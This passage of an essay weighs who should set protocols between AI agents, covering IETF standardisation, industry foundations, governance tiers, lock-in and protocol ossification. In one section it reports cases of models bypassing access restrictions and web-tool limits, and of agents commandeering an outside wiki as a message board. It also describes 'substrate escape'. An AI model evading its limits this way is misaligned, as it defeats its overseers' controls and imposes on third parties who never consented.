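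The last two rows are more worrying for an organisation that believes in running code. More than three times as many people offered to write or review documents (154) as offered to build anything (42). The second figure may understate the interest, because the chairs added the question about implementation during the session and far fewer people answered it, but the gap is still large.

### What the objectors wanted

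Several people doubted that anything was missing. Santosh Pallagatti observed that MCP and A2A already manage sessions at scale, and asked why their developers would rebuild them on top of an IETF protocol. Parisa Foroughi pointed out that A2A already gives agents working towards the same goal a shared identifier. Richard Barnes suspected this was a job for applications rather than protocols, and Nottingham asked why the programs at each end couldn't handle it themselves.

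Others thought the work was premature. If the traveller's assistant hires a travel agency's agent, which hires a hotel's agent, each must be told what it may do on the traveller's behalf. Stephen Farrell warned that passing this information along would be very complicated and that nobody had yet shown it could be done safely. He suggested that the IETF wait for someone else to produce a working example and then fill the gaps. Cullen Jennings of Cisco, one of the presenters, agreed that some uses might be impossible to secure today, but thought this was a reason to do the work at the IETF, which takes security and privacy seriously.

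The framework also had critics. Eliot Lear recalled an earlier IETF framework that arguably nobody ever deployed, though he thought the effort would be worthwhile if it produced one or two usable parts. Mike Blanche and Muhammad Jadoon complained that the term "agent" was unclear. Naveed Ihsanullah asked who would still be accountable for an agent's actions after its credentials expired.

Ted Hardie probably made the most productive suggestion: that the group drop the idea of a session layer and work on how context (information about a task's purpose and progress) moves between companies as agents join and leave. Presented that way, the work would look less like a replacement for MCP and A2A. Jonathan Rosenberg said this helped and restated the proposal as a protocol for managing context. Brian Trammell agreed that the scope should shrink but thought the term "context propagation" would confuse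 AI researchers.

Defenders of standards bodies have this kind of exchange in mind. People with no stake in the draft found problems with it, and at least one of its supporters changed how he described it. When Alice and Bob negotiated their weather protocol in Agora's first demonstration, nobody else was there to raise questions, such as how it should handle fog.

Even a successful working group would leave agents plenty to decide, because its draft charter ruled out standardising how agents behave, make decisions or plan. The group could produce a reliable way to cancel a hotel booking, but agents would still have to work out between them whether a hostel is an acceptable substitute.

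### What happened after Vienna

After the show of hands, the chairs still had to confirm the results on a mailing list and reopen the scope there, and the IESG has to approve a charter before a working group exists. According to the minutes of another July session, on how agents find each other, the responsible area director, Éric Vyncke, told IETF participants that if their discussion was far enough along by September, the leadership could take it up in October and the group could be ready in November. Even this fast schedule takes about four months to start a group.

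The agenda for a session on auditing agents at IETF 127, held in San Francisco in November, listed agentproto as related work. The effort was evidently still of interest, but the listing doesn't establish that the group had a charter. The agenda for a session labelled "atp" at the same meeting covers Authenticated Transfer, an unrelated project on data repositories and the addresses that point to them.

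The wait is longer after a group forms. Christian Huitema, in RFC 8963 (2021), traced a sample of RFCs that the IETF approved in 2018. The average RFC took three years and four months from first draft to publication, including two years and ten months in the working group. At that pace, a protocol first drafted in November 2026 would be published in early 2030. Most of the industry already uses MCP, which is only two years old.

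### The industry route

The companies that build agents have a faster alternative. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, set up the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. The new foundation's first projects were MCP; goose, an agent from the payments company Block; and AGENTS.md, OpenAI's format for instructing coding agents. A2A, which Google had already handed to the Linux Foundation, joined them in August 2026.

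Unlike the IETF, which works by consensus, the foundation has a governing board that votes on budgets and on which projects to admit. Companies that pay for the highest tier of membership have their own representatives on the board. The board doesn't write the protocols, because each project keeps control of its technical direction. When MCP joined, a small group of maintainers decided on changes to it, and the lead maintainers could overrule the others. A2A had a steering committee, and in August 2025, a year before the move, its members came from Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Salesforce, ServiceNow, SAP and IBM.

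A2A Protocol's announcement, *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026), describes the foundation as neutral and credits it with protecting A2A from control by a single vendor. That is an improvement on a protocol that one company can change at will. But the announcement does not explain who will vote on A2A's future, and a committee of large vendors can be neutral among its members while overlooking everyone else. Both projects work in public and let outsiders propose changes, but they don't have the IETF's rule that someone must address an objection before the work can proceed.

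The main advantage of this route is speed. While IETF participants were debating whether to build a session layer, MCP, the best-known agent protocol, was removing its own. Maxwell Gerber pointed out in Vienna that the next version of MCP would drop sessions, and that version came out five days later. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* describes it as a break with the earlier standard, especially for services that run many copies of the same server. The new version is stateless, so a server no longer has to remember earlier messages from a client, and any copy can answer any request.

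Supporters of the IETF proposal disagreed about what this meant. Thomas McCarthy-Howe thought it did not affect a separate layer underneath. Rosenberg took MCP's difficulty in supporting sessions at large scale as evidence that someone needed to design a better way to do it.

Fast changes also make work for people who had no part in them. Ghumare explains that version 1.0 of A2A changed a task status in its messages from "working" to "TASK_STATE_WORKING". The change is simple, but a program that looks for the old word will miss the new one, so every company with such a program had to update it.

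### How governments backed the wrong protocol

The strongest objection to standards bodies is that a committee may finish its work after everyone has settled on something else. This happened to OSI, the officially backed rival to TCP/IP.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) began work on Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) in the late 1970s. National delegations had to agree on the design, and in 1984 they published a model that divided networking into seven layers, which students still learn. The protocols for those layers took longer. Delegations often resolved disagreements by including several options, so two products could follow the standard and still fail to work together. ISO also charged for copies of its documents.

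Meanwhile, TCP/IP was in use. ARPANET switched to it on 1 January 1983, and later that year the University of California, Berkeley, included it in its version of the Unix operating system, which many universities ran. Engineers could read the specifications for free, write software that implemented them and test it against other people's.

The US government nevertheless chose OSI. In 1988 it published a rule requiring federal agencies to ask for OSI when they bought new network equipment, starting in August 1990. Agencies found that TCP/IP products were cheaper and easier to get, and many kept buying them. The government dropped the requirement in 1995.

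OSI came close to winning inside the internet community too. In 1992 the IAB, which then had the final say on internet standards, proposed basing the next version of the Internet Protocol on one of OSI's protocols. IETF participants were furious that a small board had made the decision without them. At their meeting that July, David Clark presented his creed, which also rejects "kings, presidents and voting". The IAB backed down, and the IESG soon took over its power to approve standards.

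Critics of committees can fairly cite OSI as a warning. Several governments mandated it, but that did not make up for its late and complicated specifications, and mandating IETF agent protocols might work no better. If a small group of MCP maintainers can overtake the IETF, agents that negotiate a protocol in three messages can overtake both.

However, OSI lost to TCP/IP, a protocol that people wrote and the IETF then maintained for decades. A small group of researchers with military funding designed TCP/IP in the 1970s, and the IETF first met in 1986, three years after ARPANET had switched to it. Similarly, Netscape, a browser company, created the web encryption protocol SSL in the mid-1990s, and the IETF took it over and published a revised version as TLS in 1999. In both cases the standards body took charge of something that already worked, much as Farrell recommended in Vienna.

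That gives standards bodies a plausible role even when they are slow, but a smaller one than their strongest supporters want. Someone else makes the first choices, and the standards body inherits the mistakes. The role also depends on the original developers being willing to hand over control. There are some signs that agent developers are willing, since a representative of MCP proposed a change to the agentproto charter before the Vienna session ended. But Google and Anthropic took their protocols to the Linux Foundation, not to the IETF.

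### AI inside the standards bodies

Human and AI standards are already harder to separate than this argument implies. Orie Steele, one of the two chairs in Vienna, used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to compile the draft minutes from two people's session notes, the chat transcript and the slides. The IETF minutes disclose this, leave responsibility for the final version with the chairs, and include a warning to check speakers' names and affiliations against the recording.

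Minutes matter more at the IETF than in most organisations because the written record is part of what makes a decision legitimate. If a model omitted or softened an objection, the group might never address it. As a safeguard in this case, everyone who had spoken could read the draft and ask for a correction.

The IETF is still working out rules for AI-written specifications. The disclosure guidelines circulated in May are an Internet-Draft, which has no official standing and expires after six months unless renewed. Some existing duties apply however the text is produced, so a participant who submits a model's draft must still disclose any relevant patents they know of and defend the design when others object.

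AI could shorten the years a protocol spends in a working group, since models can quickly write drafts, compare versions and build test software. It will probably do less to speed up the part where people read a proposal and decide whether they support it, and could even slow that part down. Resnick's rule protects a group from a crowd that turns up without reasons, but a language model can generate many reasons. A company that wanted to delay a rival's protocol could have its agents post hundreds of plausible technical objections, and the working group would have to read them all to find the new ones.

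## The case for letting agents decide within limits set by people

A standards body is slow largely because it has to hear from everyone a protocol might affect. If a protocol affects only two companies and both have agreed to it, there is nobody else to hear from. Supporters of a middle position therefore make an argument from reach, that agents should be allowed to write protocols but people should take over more of the decision as a protocol affects more parties who never consented to it.

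### How reach applies to the five steps

The restaurant chain and its supplier both chose to use agents, both can refuse a format, and both save money if it works. The café that buys from the same supplier has no such choice, and it is worse off once the supplier's agent refuses orders in any other format. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) warn more generally that better cooperation among agents could harm people outside the group, such as those less able to use the technology.

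On the five-step scale of what agents decide, the argument gives roughly these answers.

| Step | Whom the choice usually affects | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Which existing protocol to use | The two parties | Agents |
| 2. The settings within a protocol | The two parties | Agents, unless a change cuts off other users |
| 3. How to combine protocols | The two parties and any service they bring in | Agents, within the permissions they already have |
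| 4. A new protocol for their own use | The two principals, who may not be able to read it | Agents, if they keep a record that their principals can read |
| 5. A new protocol that outsiders must follow | People who had no say | People |

The steps are only a rough guide to how many people a decision affects. If a large supplier's agent stops supporting an old version of A2A, it has only changed a setting, but it may cut off hundreds of customers with outdated software. Two agents in one warehouse could invent an entire language without affecting anyone outside it.

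### Who has the authority to set limits

People can limit an agent-made rule only if someone has authority over the agents that use it. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, wrote *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) for the Australian government. The paper sorts deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

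Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent, sets their goals and permissions, and controls the channels they use. Reid and colleagues give the example of an office chatbot that asks a booking agent for flights to Sydney. If the chatbot sends free text, the booking agent may assume the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and book a business-class flight from the wrong airport. If it sends a form, the empty fields for airport and cabin class prompt the booking agent to ask for those details.

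It hardly matters whether a person or an agent designs that form, because the company can read, test and withdraw it the same afternoon, and any mistake would mainly harm the company itself. But Reid and colleagues warn that organisations can wrongly assume they are in this tier. If a customer starts using an agent to deal with the company's chatbot, the system includes an agent that the company doesn't control.

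Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules, but each still controls its own agents. A joint agreement covers obligations and disputes, and shared software checks identities and message formats. Agents that use the same format can still interpret a message differently, as Reid and colleagues show with an order for a quantity of 18 coffees on "03-07-2026". The buyer's agent means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier's agent reads it as 18 crates on 3 July. It would make sense for people to define terms such as "quantity" and "delivery", and for agents to work out the shortest way to send them.

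Agents can also leave the agreed system. Reid and colleagues call it "substrate escape" when someone induces an agent to act through channels its organisation doesn't control, for instance by proposing a different protocol. They suggest letting agents connect only to approved services and treating any web address from the other side only as content. Applied strictly, these rules would block Agora, whose messages include the address where the receiver can download an unfamiliar protocol document. Companies that wanted their agents to negotiate protocols would need to host the documents somewhere they all trusted.

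In open environments, nobody governs the whole system. A company can restrict its own agent to a narrow job, or have it deal only with agents that follow certain voluntary standards, but it can't make someone else's agent follow or abandon a rule. Agents have already made some conventions in these conditions. In Sage's AI Village, where agents from leading developers have shared an environment for over a year, the agents built a public code repository through which outside agents could contact them, and revised the repository's conventions when outside agents had trouble with them.

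Reid and colleagues also cite research from the UK's AI Security Institute on tools that agents access through MCP. The share of these tools with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. Writing a tool is different from setting a rule for strangers, however, and Reid and colleagues say nobody has yet seen agents shape their shared infrastructure on a large scale.

The middle position is awkward because people can limit agents most easily in the single-company tier, where an agent-made rule affects few others, and least easily in open environments, where it could affect the most. People may have some time to prepare. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, they found few that deliberately connected agents to one another, and most agents that dealt with outsiders had narrow jobs. For example, Pactum's agents negotiate with suppliers for Walmart,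 but the suppliers still use people to negotiate.

### A small core with freedom above it

If nobody can supervise agents in the open, people might still standardise the few things that all agents need to share. Sharma, de Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Agentic AI Needs Interoperability Across Ecosystems*, propose a core of this kind called the Web of Agents. It has four parts and takes most of its technology from the existing web:

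- **Messaging.** Agents send each other ordinary HTTP requests, as browsers do.
- **Interaction documents.** Each agent publishes a description of the input it needs and the output it gives.
- **Memory.** Web sessions keep track of a conversation, and databases store anything an agent needs for longer.
- **Discovery.** Each agent has a web address and puts a description of its abilities in a standard place, where search engines can find it.

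Agents have the most freedom in their interaction documents, which have no required structure. One agent could publish structured data and another plain English, because a language model can read both. The supplier's agent could describe its short order format in its interaction document and revise it at any time. Unlike an Agora protocol document, an interaction document can set out one agent's terms without negotiation.

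Sharma and colleagues reject two other ways to connect agents that use different protocols. They expect a single compulsory protocol to stifle new ideas and perhaps fail anyway, as OSI did. They also doubt that translators between protocols will last, because translators break when either protocol changes and give attackers another target, as bridges between blockchains have done. The number needed also grows quickly, and connecting every pair among ten protocols would take 45 translators. Marro and Torr are more hopeful about translation because agents can now write the code easily, but someone would still have to keep all 45 secure.

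Sharma and colleagues want a few standards set early, though some people think it is too soon to standardise anything. They point to messaging apps, which grew popular without being compatible and left users locked in. They want so few standards because they accept that early ones can slow progress. HTTP and HTML, the format of web pages, also started small and gained features as people found uses for them.

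Even a small core can be contentious. Sharma and colleagues included sessions, which MCP has since dropped. More seriously, the core does not limit reach. A supplier whose interaction document accepts only the short format would comply fully with the Web of Agents. The café could find and read the rule more easily, but it would still have no way to object.

Chan and colleagues propose that people build "agent infrastructure", shared systems outside the agents that shape what the agents can do. They compare it to traffic lights and roundabouts, which guide everyone on the road, rather than to driving lessons, which change the individual driver. It would include ways to link an agent to a legally responsible person, to step in while the agent is acting, and to reverse what it has done. They also expect agents to negotiate some rules themselves, such as how to treat confidential information,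 and cite Agora as a way to do this.

Some of this infrastructure could arrive well before any common standard. Chan and colleagues point out that a company benefits from being able to interrupt its own agent even if no one else can interrupt theirs, whereas a communication protocol is useful only if the other side has it too. The market may still supply too few of these controls, because a company has much less reason to stop its agent from inconveniencing other businesses than to stop it from overspending.

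### Whether approval would cost more than it saves

Supporters of agent freedom object that human approval would wipe out the savings that make agent-written protocols attractive. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that human review reduces speed and scale. Agora's weather protocol saved about two cents per use. If an employee earning $30 an hour spent five minutes checking the protocol, the check would add $2.50, and the protocol would pay for itself on the 128th use instead of the third. A restaurant that orders once a day would take about four months to reach that point.

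The argument from reach avoids much of this cost, because a format that binds only its two authors would need no approval. A format that binds many customers would be used far more, so at the same prices, a supplier with 200 orders a day would recover the $2.50 on the first day.

Properly consulting those customers would take much more than five minutes of one employee's time. The supplier in this example saves at most about $1,460 a year, and a few meetings could use that up. It could avoid the meetings by continuing to accept orders in English, at about two cents each, from anyone who doesn't want the new format. When the savings are small, leaving a protocol optional may be cheaper than making it binding in a way that is fair to the people it affects.

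Asking people for approval less often might also make their approval more meaningful. Chan and colleagues warn that people may ignore an agent's warnings if they come too often, much as internet users rarely read terms of service. An employee who had to approve every private format would probably start clicking "yes" without reading.

Limits can also amount to a ban. Reid and colleagues report that many agent systems never get beyond trials, because risk assessors won't approve behaviour that nobody can list in advance. One remedy they raise is to have the agent submit its plans for approval, so the assessor doesn't have to approve everything it might do. This approach suits written protocols well, because an assessor can read them before anyone uses them.

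### Agents that work around their limits

Opponents of agent-made protocols also object that limits do little good if agents get around them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, provides some evidence for this objection. It describes cases in which Claude, the company's model, got past a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee, and others in which Claude used link-shortening services to evade limits in its own web tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. It still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

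None of these cases involved agents writing rules for others. More serious incidents occurred during cybersecurity exercises, but Anthropic said each involved a single copy of Claude that did not try to coordinate with other agents. An agent taking a shortcut to finish a task is quite different from a group of agents imposing a protocol on strangers.

Still, agents sometimes improvise ways to communicate. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had confirmed an incident in which agents turned a little-known German wiki into a message board. The Nightingale Collective, which investigated the incident, found about 18,000 posts from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and were working on a web research task. The wiki's owners hadn't offered it for this purpose, so the arrangement affected an outsider from the start.

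An agent that can evade a limit may also be able to evade a ban on agent-made protocols, so the evidence counts against relying on an agent's obedience under either policy. Software outside the agent's control is a better way to enforce a limit, although the link-shortening cases show that software can have gaps too. For the order format, the supplier could keep a separate channel for orders in English and give its agent no permission to close it. The agent could then create any number of formats without preventing anyone from ordering.

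### When a local format spreads

Opponents also worry that a private protocol could come into general use before anyone reviews it. Suppose one restaurant adopts the short format, then ten more copy it, then a second supplier starts accepting it. Each adoption is voluntary and affects only a few parties, so none requires human approval. By the time a newcomer needs the format to buy vegetables, there may be no single decision to challenge. Reid and colleagues list this as a risk in open environments, where informal habits can outlast the agents that started them and become hard to change once enough others follow.

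People could watch for this by counting each protocol's users. Agora would make that fairly simple, because its messages carry the protocol's hash. A marketplace could track how many companies used each hash and call in a person when the number passed some threshold. But this works only if the messages go through a marketplace or other shared system. In open environments, as Reid and colleagues point out, no platform sits between the participants, so nobody can count the users.

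A supplier can check with a person before it stops accepting orders in English, since it can detect when it is about to do so. This check would catch the most obvious way for a format to become binding, but it would miss a format that spreads because each newcomer copies the others, without any supplier refusing an order.

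## Would protocols set by agents be hard to undo?

A format that spreads because each newcomer copies the others does little harm if its users can drop it as easily as they adopted it. People stay with an old standard because learning a new one takes effort, because their partners still use the old one, and because third parties may have built equipment around it. The effort of learning seems a small obstacle for agents, which can read a new protocol document and write code for it within minutes. It is less clear that they escape the other two problems.

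### How QWERTY outlived its purpose

Economists call it lock-in when users stay with a standard because switching on their own would leave them worse off. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) made the idea famous with the history of the QWERTY keyboard. In the 1860s, Christopher Sholes built a typewriter whose metal arms jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession. He spent years rearranging the keys to reduce the jams, and mechanics at Remington finished the layout in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, there were probably no more than about 5,000 of these machines in the United States. Rivals soon sold typewriters with no arms to jam. Some had a more sensible layout, with a home row of ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words.

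QWERTY won anyway, and David attributes this to touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and which people learned on Remington's QWERTY keyboard from the start. Because typists' skills had to match their machines, each office that bought a QWERTY machine gave typists more reason to learn QWERTY, and each typist who learned it gave offices more reason to buy one. Typists could not easily relearn, but manufacturers could easily move the keys, so between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of rival machines began offering QWERTY as an option.

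The last of these conditions is much weaker for agents. Typists' habits were the most expensive part of the system to change, but an agent can learn a new format by reading a document. The other two conditions still hold, because a format is useful only if the agent at the other end also uses it.

### How chance can pick the winner

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) models this process with two technologies competing for users who arrive one at a time in random order. Half of the users prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. *Path Dependence*, Puffert's survey of the debate, gives an example in which users who prefer A initially get a value of 10 from A and 8 from B, and the other users get the reverse. Every ten adoptions add 1 to a technology's value. While the two are close, everyone picks their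 favourite. If chance puts A more than 20 adoptions ahead, even users who prefer B get more from A, so B never gains another user.

The winner can also be the worse technology. In a variant of the model, A is worth 10 to the first user and gains 1 with every ten adoptions, while B starts at 4 and gains 3. The first user picks A, which makes A more attractive to the next. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19 to a new user, but B would have been worth 31 if everyone had chosen it. An agent told to minimise the cost of today's order would choose the same way, preferring a short format that works now to a fuller one that would be better once many suppliers accept it.

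### How often lock-in does harm

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, the best-known critics of this theory, object that people in real markets look ahead. If B has an owner, the owner can sell it below cost until enough people use it, then raise the price. Users can also agree among themselves to switch.

Liebowitz and Margolis also dispute the history. David had cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s, in which retraining typists on the rival Dvorak layout paid for itself within ten days, but *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) found virtually no evidence that Dvorak was better. The ergonomic studies it cited put Dvorak's advantage at 2% to 6% at most, according to Puffert, although the ergonomics specialist Donald Norman estimates about 10%. Laboratory evidence is consistent with their argument. In a 2009 article quoted in Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), Tanjim Hossain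 and John Morgan reported that participants in their experimental markets never stayed with an inferior product.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in *Path Dependence*, separate three claims that people often confuse. The first is that a past choice persists but does no harm. The second is that it turns out badly in a way nobody could have foreseen and is costly to change. The third is that it was a bad choice when a better alternative was available whose benefits would have exceeded its costs. Only the third describes a market failure, and they find no evidence of it in private markets.

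Puffert's strongest counterexample is the small coal wagon that British railways used until the middle of the twentieth century. One historian estimates that larger wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56%. But collieries and other firms owned many of the wagons, regulation protected those owners, and a railway would have saved little until a large proportion of the old wagons had been removed. The small wagons disappeared only after the government nationalised both the railways and the mines. Puffert isn't certain that this meets Liebowitz and Margolis's test, because nobody has worked out whether the gain would have covered the cost of changing the institutions.

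That test matters less for agents' protocols than for economics. A rule that turned out badly can be hard to undo whether or not it counts as a market failure. Agents may be especially prone to this kind of mistake, since they can settle a format in three messages and spread it before anyone knows how well it works. Foresight may also help less than Liebowitz and Margolis suggest. Arthur (1989) found in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* that it can make lock-in worse, because people who expect a technology to win have a reason to choose it now.

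### What cheap translation changes

A small example shows why users stay with an existing protocol and how agents could help them switch. Suppose 100 users share a protocol, and each gains 1 from every partner it can reach, for a total of 99. A new protocol would give each user an extra 20, say through cheaper messages, and would cost 5 to adopt. The protocols are incompatible, and each user can run only one.

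A user who moves alone reaches nobody and gets 20 − 5 = 15, compared with 99 for staying. If everyone moves, each gets 99 + 20 − 5 = 114, so all 100 would be better off, but none has a reason to go first.

They don't all need to move, however. If 86 users move together, each reaches 85 others and gets 85 + 15 = 100, slightly more than before. A smaller group could start the process if it accepted a temporary loss. Once 43 users have moved, each remaining user can reach only 56 others but would get 43 + 15 = 58 by moving, so the rest have a reason to follow.

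Agents might coordinate a switch better than typists could. Each could promise to switch on a certain date if at least 85 others did the same, and software could easily collect the 86 promises. Someone would still need to know who the users were, which is difficult for a format that spread by copying.

Translation lets one participant leave the old protocol without the others' agreement. Suppose the lone mover has an agent that converts messages to and from the old protocol, which reduces the mover's benefit by t per partner. The mover now reaches all 99 partners and gets 114 − 99t. Moving alone is worthwhile if 99t is below 15, so t must be less than about 0.15.

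| What one user does | What that user gets |
|---|---|
| Stays, along with everyone else | 99 |
| Moves alone, without translation | 15 |
| Moves alone, with translation at 0.20 per partner | 94.2 |
| Moves alone, with translation at 0.10 per partner | 104.1 |
| Moves along with everyone else | 114 |

This is a simple version of Marro and Torr's argument. They expect agents to make translation nearly free, and if they are right, each user could leave a bad protocol without waiting for the others. The 99 old partners all use the same format, so one converter could serve them all. Most of t would then come from running the converter, checking it and dealing with its mistakes.

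But the result depends on the mover getting the full 20 immediately. If half of that benefit comes only after partners have moved too, t must be below about 0.05. If all of it does, a lone mover gets at most 94 even with free translation, so nobody moves first. A new field for allergy notes would be an example of this last case, because a restaurant gains nothing from it until the supplier's agent can read it, and no converter can carry the notes through an old format that has no place for them.

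### The long move to IPv6

The internet has been in roughly this position for a quarter of a century. Every device needs an address to receive data, and version 4 of the Internet Protocol (IPv4) allows only about four billion. By 1994 the IETF had chosen a successor, IPv6, which allows vastly more, and it published the first complete specification in 1998. Huston (2025) writes in *Whatever happened to IPv6?* that nobody in the early 1990s could imagine the move taking more than five years.

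Ford (2026), in *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority*, reports that the share of Google's users who reached it over IPv6 passed half for the first time on 28 March 2026, at 50.10%. APNIC, the registry that hands out internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, puts the worldwide figure at 42% in *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026), after weighting each economy by its estimated number of internet users. Countries range from 73% in France to 10% in Spain and 4% in Egypt. These figures count people, and the share of traffic can be quite different. In a reply titled *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6* (2026), the network engineer Randy Bush pointed out that IPv6 carried only about 10% of the traffic at a large exchange in Seattle.

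APNIC's *The IPv6 transition* (2024) explains why IPv6 was slow to replace IPv4. IPv6 was no faster or more secure, and its main benefit was to avoid a future shortage of addresses. Software developers saw no point in supporting it until operating systems did. Operating system makers were waiting for internet providers, and providers were waiting for software that used it. When operating systems did add support first, most of the network around their users still ran only IPv4. Automatic tunnels carried IPv6 traffic across that network, but they failed between 20% and 40% of the time, which hurt IPv6's reputation.

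Meanwhile, network operators coped with the shortage by using network address translation (NAT), which lets many devices share one IPv4 address and which any network can install without waiting for others. By late 2024, some 20 billion devices were sharing about 3 billion addresses. The registries had begun to run out of fresh IPv4 addresses in 2011, but the pressure to move never became acute. APNIC calculated that if the trend since 2020 continues in a straight line, the move will finish in late 2045, about half a century after the IETF chose IPv6.

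NAT is a kind of translation that helped people stay on an old standard, which counts against the idea that translation frees people from old standards. In the example of 100 users, suppose a patch to the old protocol gave each user an extra 10, minus 1 for the patch itself. Staying would then be worth 108, and moving together would gain each user only 6 instead of 15. Agents that easily patch and convert old formats could have the same effect. Whether people stay or move probably depends on whether the new protocol offers something a converter can't imitate.

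This lock-in was expensive but not disastrous, because the internet kept working throughout. Operators now run both protocols with translators between them, and programs that need more than a simple connection must work out what kind of NAT is in the way.

### How devices in the middle froze TLS

A protocol ossifies when it can no longer change because deployed systems depend on its present form. This differs from the problem with IPv6 because the two ends of a connection may both want the change and still be unable to make it.

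TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, had a simple upgrade procedure. A browser sent the number of the newest version it supported, and the server replied with the newest version that both supported. Sullivan's *Why TLS 1.3 isn't in browsers yet* reports that when engineers tried this with TLS 1.3, over 3% of servers in many tests dropped the connection when they received the unfamiliar number. The servers' programmers had made a mistake that nobody could notice until a new version existed.

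The designers got around this by having browsers send the old version number and list the versions they actually supported in a separate field. They then had trouble with middleboxes, devices that companies and mobile networks place between users and websites to inspect traffic. TLS 1.3 had dropped some fields that no longer did anything, but middleboxes still relied on them. In a trial that began in February 2017, Chrome's connections to Gmail succeeded 98.3% of the time with TLS 1.2 and only 92.3% with TLS 1.3. Firefox's connections to Cloudflare fell from 97.8% to 96.1%. In October 2017, the engineer Eric Rescorla told the IETF's TLS mailing list that later measurements of the extra failures ranged from almost none at Facebook to about 3.4% at Chrome.

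Rescorla saw two options. The first was for browsers to retry a failed connection with an older version, as they had done during earlier upgrades. That had let an attacker on the network fake a failure and push a browser all the way back to SSL 3, an ancestor of TLS, and in 2014 a researcher at Google published a way to read encrypted data sent over it. The second was to disguise TLS 1.3 as TLS 1.2 by putting the useless fields back and filling them with dummy values. In Chrome's test of the disguise, 98.8% of connections succeeded, slightly more than with TLS 1.2. Cloudflare reports that Chrome and Firefox could then turn TLS 1.3 on for everyone, and TLS 1.3's share of connections to Cloudflare's sites rose from 0.06% to between 5% and 6% in about five months.

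The engineers got their upgrade more than a year late, with dummy fields in it. None of the middlebox makers had meant to freeze the protocol. Sullivan explains that developers test their products against the traffic they can see, so if part of a protocol never changes in practice, somebody will treat it as permanent.

QUIC, a newer protocol for carrying web traffic, had the same trouble early on. Google launched it as an experiment in 2013, according to Langley et al. (2017). One vendor's equipment relied on the first byte of each packet because it always seemed to be the same, and when Google changed a single setting in that byte, connections broke. Google's engineers concluded, in the slides for IETF's *The QUIC Transport Protocol*, that encryption was the only protection against this. QUIC therefore hides most of its control information from the network. A few items stay visible, and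 IETF's *RFC 9312* lists the ones that will keep their place in every future version, including the version number and connection identifiers, so equipment makers can safely rely on those.

### What could ossify a protocol between agents

Several things could make agents' protocols hard to undo, even without twenty years of middleboxes built around them. The evidence on most of these things is indirect.

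The routine that an agent writes for an Agora protocol will, like a middlebox, fail on anything its author didn't expect, but it costs only a few cents to replace. Marro and Torr cite a system called Gorilla, which looks up current documentation before it writes a request and stays accurate when the specification changes. That suggests stored routines contribute little to ossification as long as something prompts the agent to rewrite them. That might not happen if a routine had been working and the company has since changed models, lost track of which programs its agents wrote, or required a person to approve each new one. An agent that wrote its routine from sample messages instead of the protocol document would also make the same mistake as the middlebox makers.

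The registries where agents find each other and each other's protocols can fall out of date. In July 2025, version 0.3 of A2A moved the card that describes an agent from one standard web address to another. A directory that checked only the old address would have missed every agent whose card had moved. Shared collections of protocols also favor whichever protocol came first. In the Agora demonstration, assistants looked for an existing protocol before they tried to negotiate a new one. This is a sensible way to save money, but it gives the existing protocol an advantage much like the early lead in Arthur's model.

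Monitoring tools are the closest match to TLS. Companies place gateways in front of their MCP servers to direct traffic, limit it and block unauthorised requests. In a post on the draft of the July 2026 version, Model Context Protocol (2026) noted that these gateways previously had to inspect the contents of messages. Under the final version, every request sent over the web must show its type and tool name in two labels outside the message, which gateways can read instead.

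The labels could well become impossible to change, since firewalls everywhere will depend on them. But the rest of the message should become easier to change, because fewer gateways will have a reason to read it. QUIC's designers similarly fixed a few visible items and hid the others. MCP's version is weaker, because gateways that can open messages may keep reading them. Hiding everything would create a different problem, since the people responsible for an agent need to see what it agreed to.

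**Models trained on old specifications.** Ghumare gives developers a table for checking their 2025 notes against A2A 1.0, and most of the entries have changed. The command "message/send", for example, is now "SendMessage". A language model that learned A2A from articles written in 2025 would presumably have the same outdated information. A server would reject its first attempt, but the model could look up the right command, so this seems more like an inconvenience than lock-in. The longer-term worry is that an older protocol has more text written about it. If new models default to the most familiar format, a popular protocol would become more popular still, as happened with David's typists. This is conjecture, and the Gorilla result counts somewhat against it.

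Groups of agents may also cling to a convention merely because the others do, with no equipment involved at all.

### What the 2026 changes to MCP and A2A show

The two main agent protocols both broke with their own past in 2026, which looks like good evidence that agent protocols can change.

Before the version of 28 July, an MCP client and server began with an exchange in which the server could issue a session number, which the client had to attach to every later request. A request failed if it reached a copy of the server that had no record of the number, so companies that ran many copies had to send each client back to the same one or give all the copies a shared memory. That version removed both the opening exchange and the session, so each request now carries everything the server needs to interpret it. A shop's server can keep track of a basket by returning a basket number, which the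 model passes back like any other piece of information.

The release also changed how a server gets more input from the client during a task. The server used to contact the client over a connection that both sides held open. Now it replies that it needs more input, and the client resends the original request with the input attached.

The Agentic AI Foundation expected the change to require modest updates for most servers that only look things up, and a broader redesign for those that relied on sessions or ran long tasks. Developer kits for four programming languages supported the new version on the day it came out, and the foundation published a migration guide the next day, *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28* (Vaswani, 2026). Three older features, including one that lets a server use the client's language model, are being phased out but will work for at least another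 twelve months. Before this release, the Agentic AI Foundation notes, MCP had no formal policy on removing features, and breaking changes could arrive without warning.

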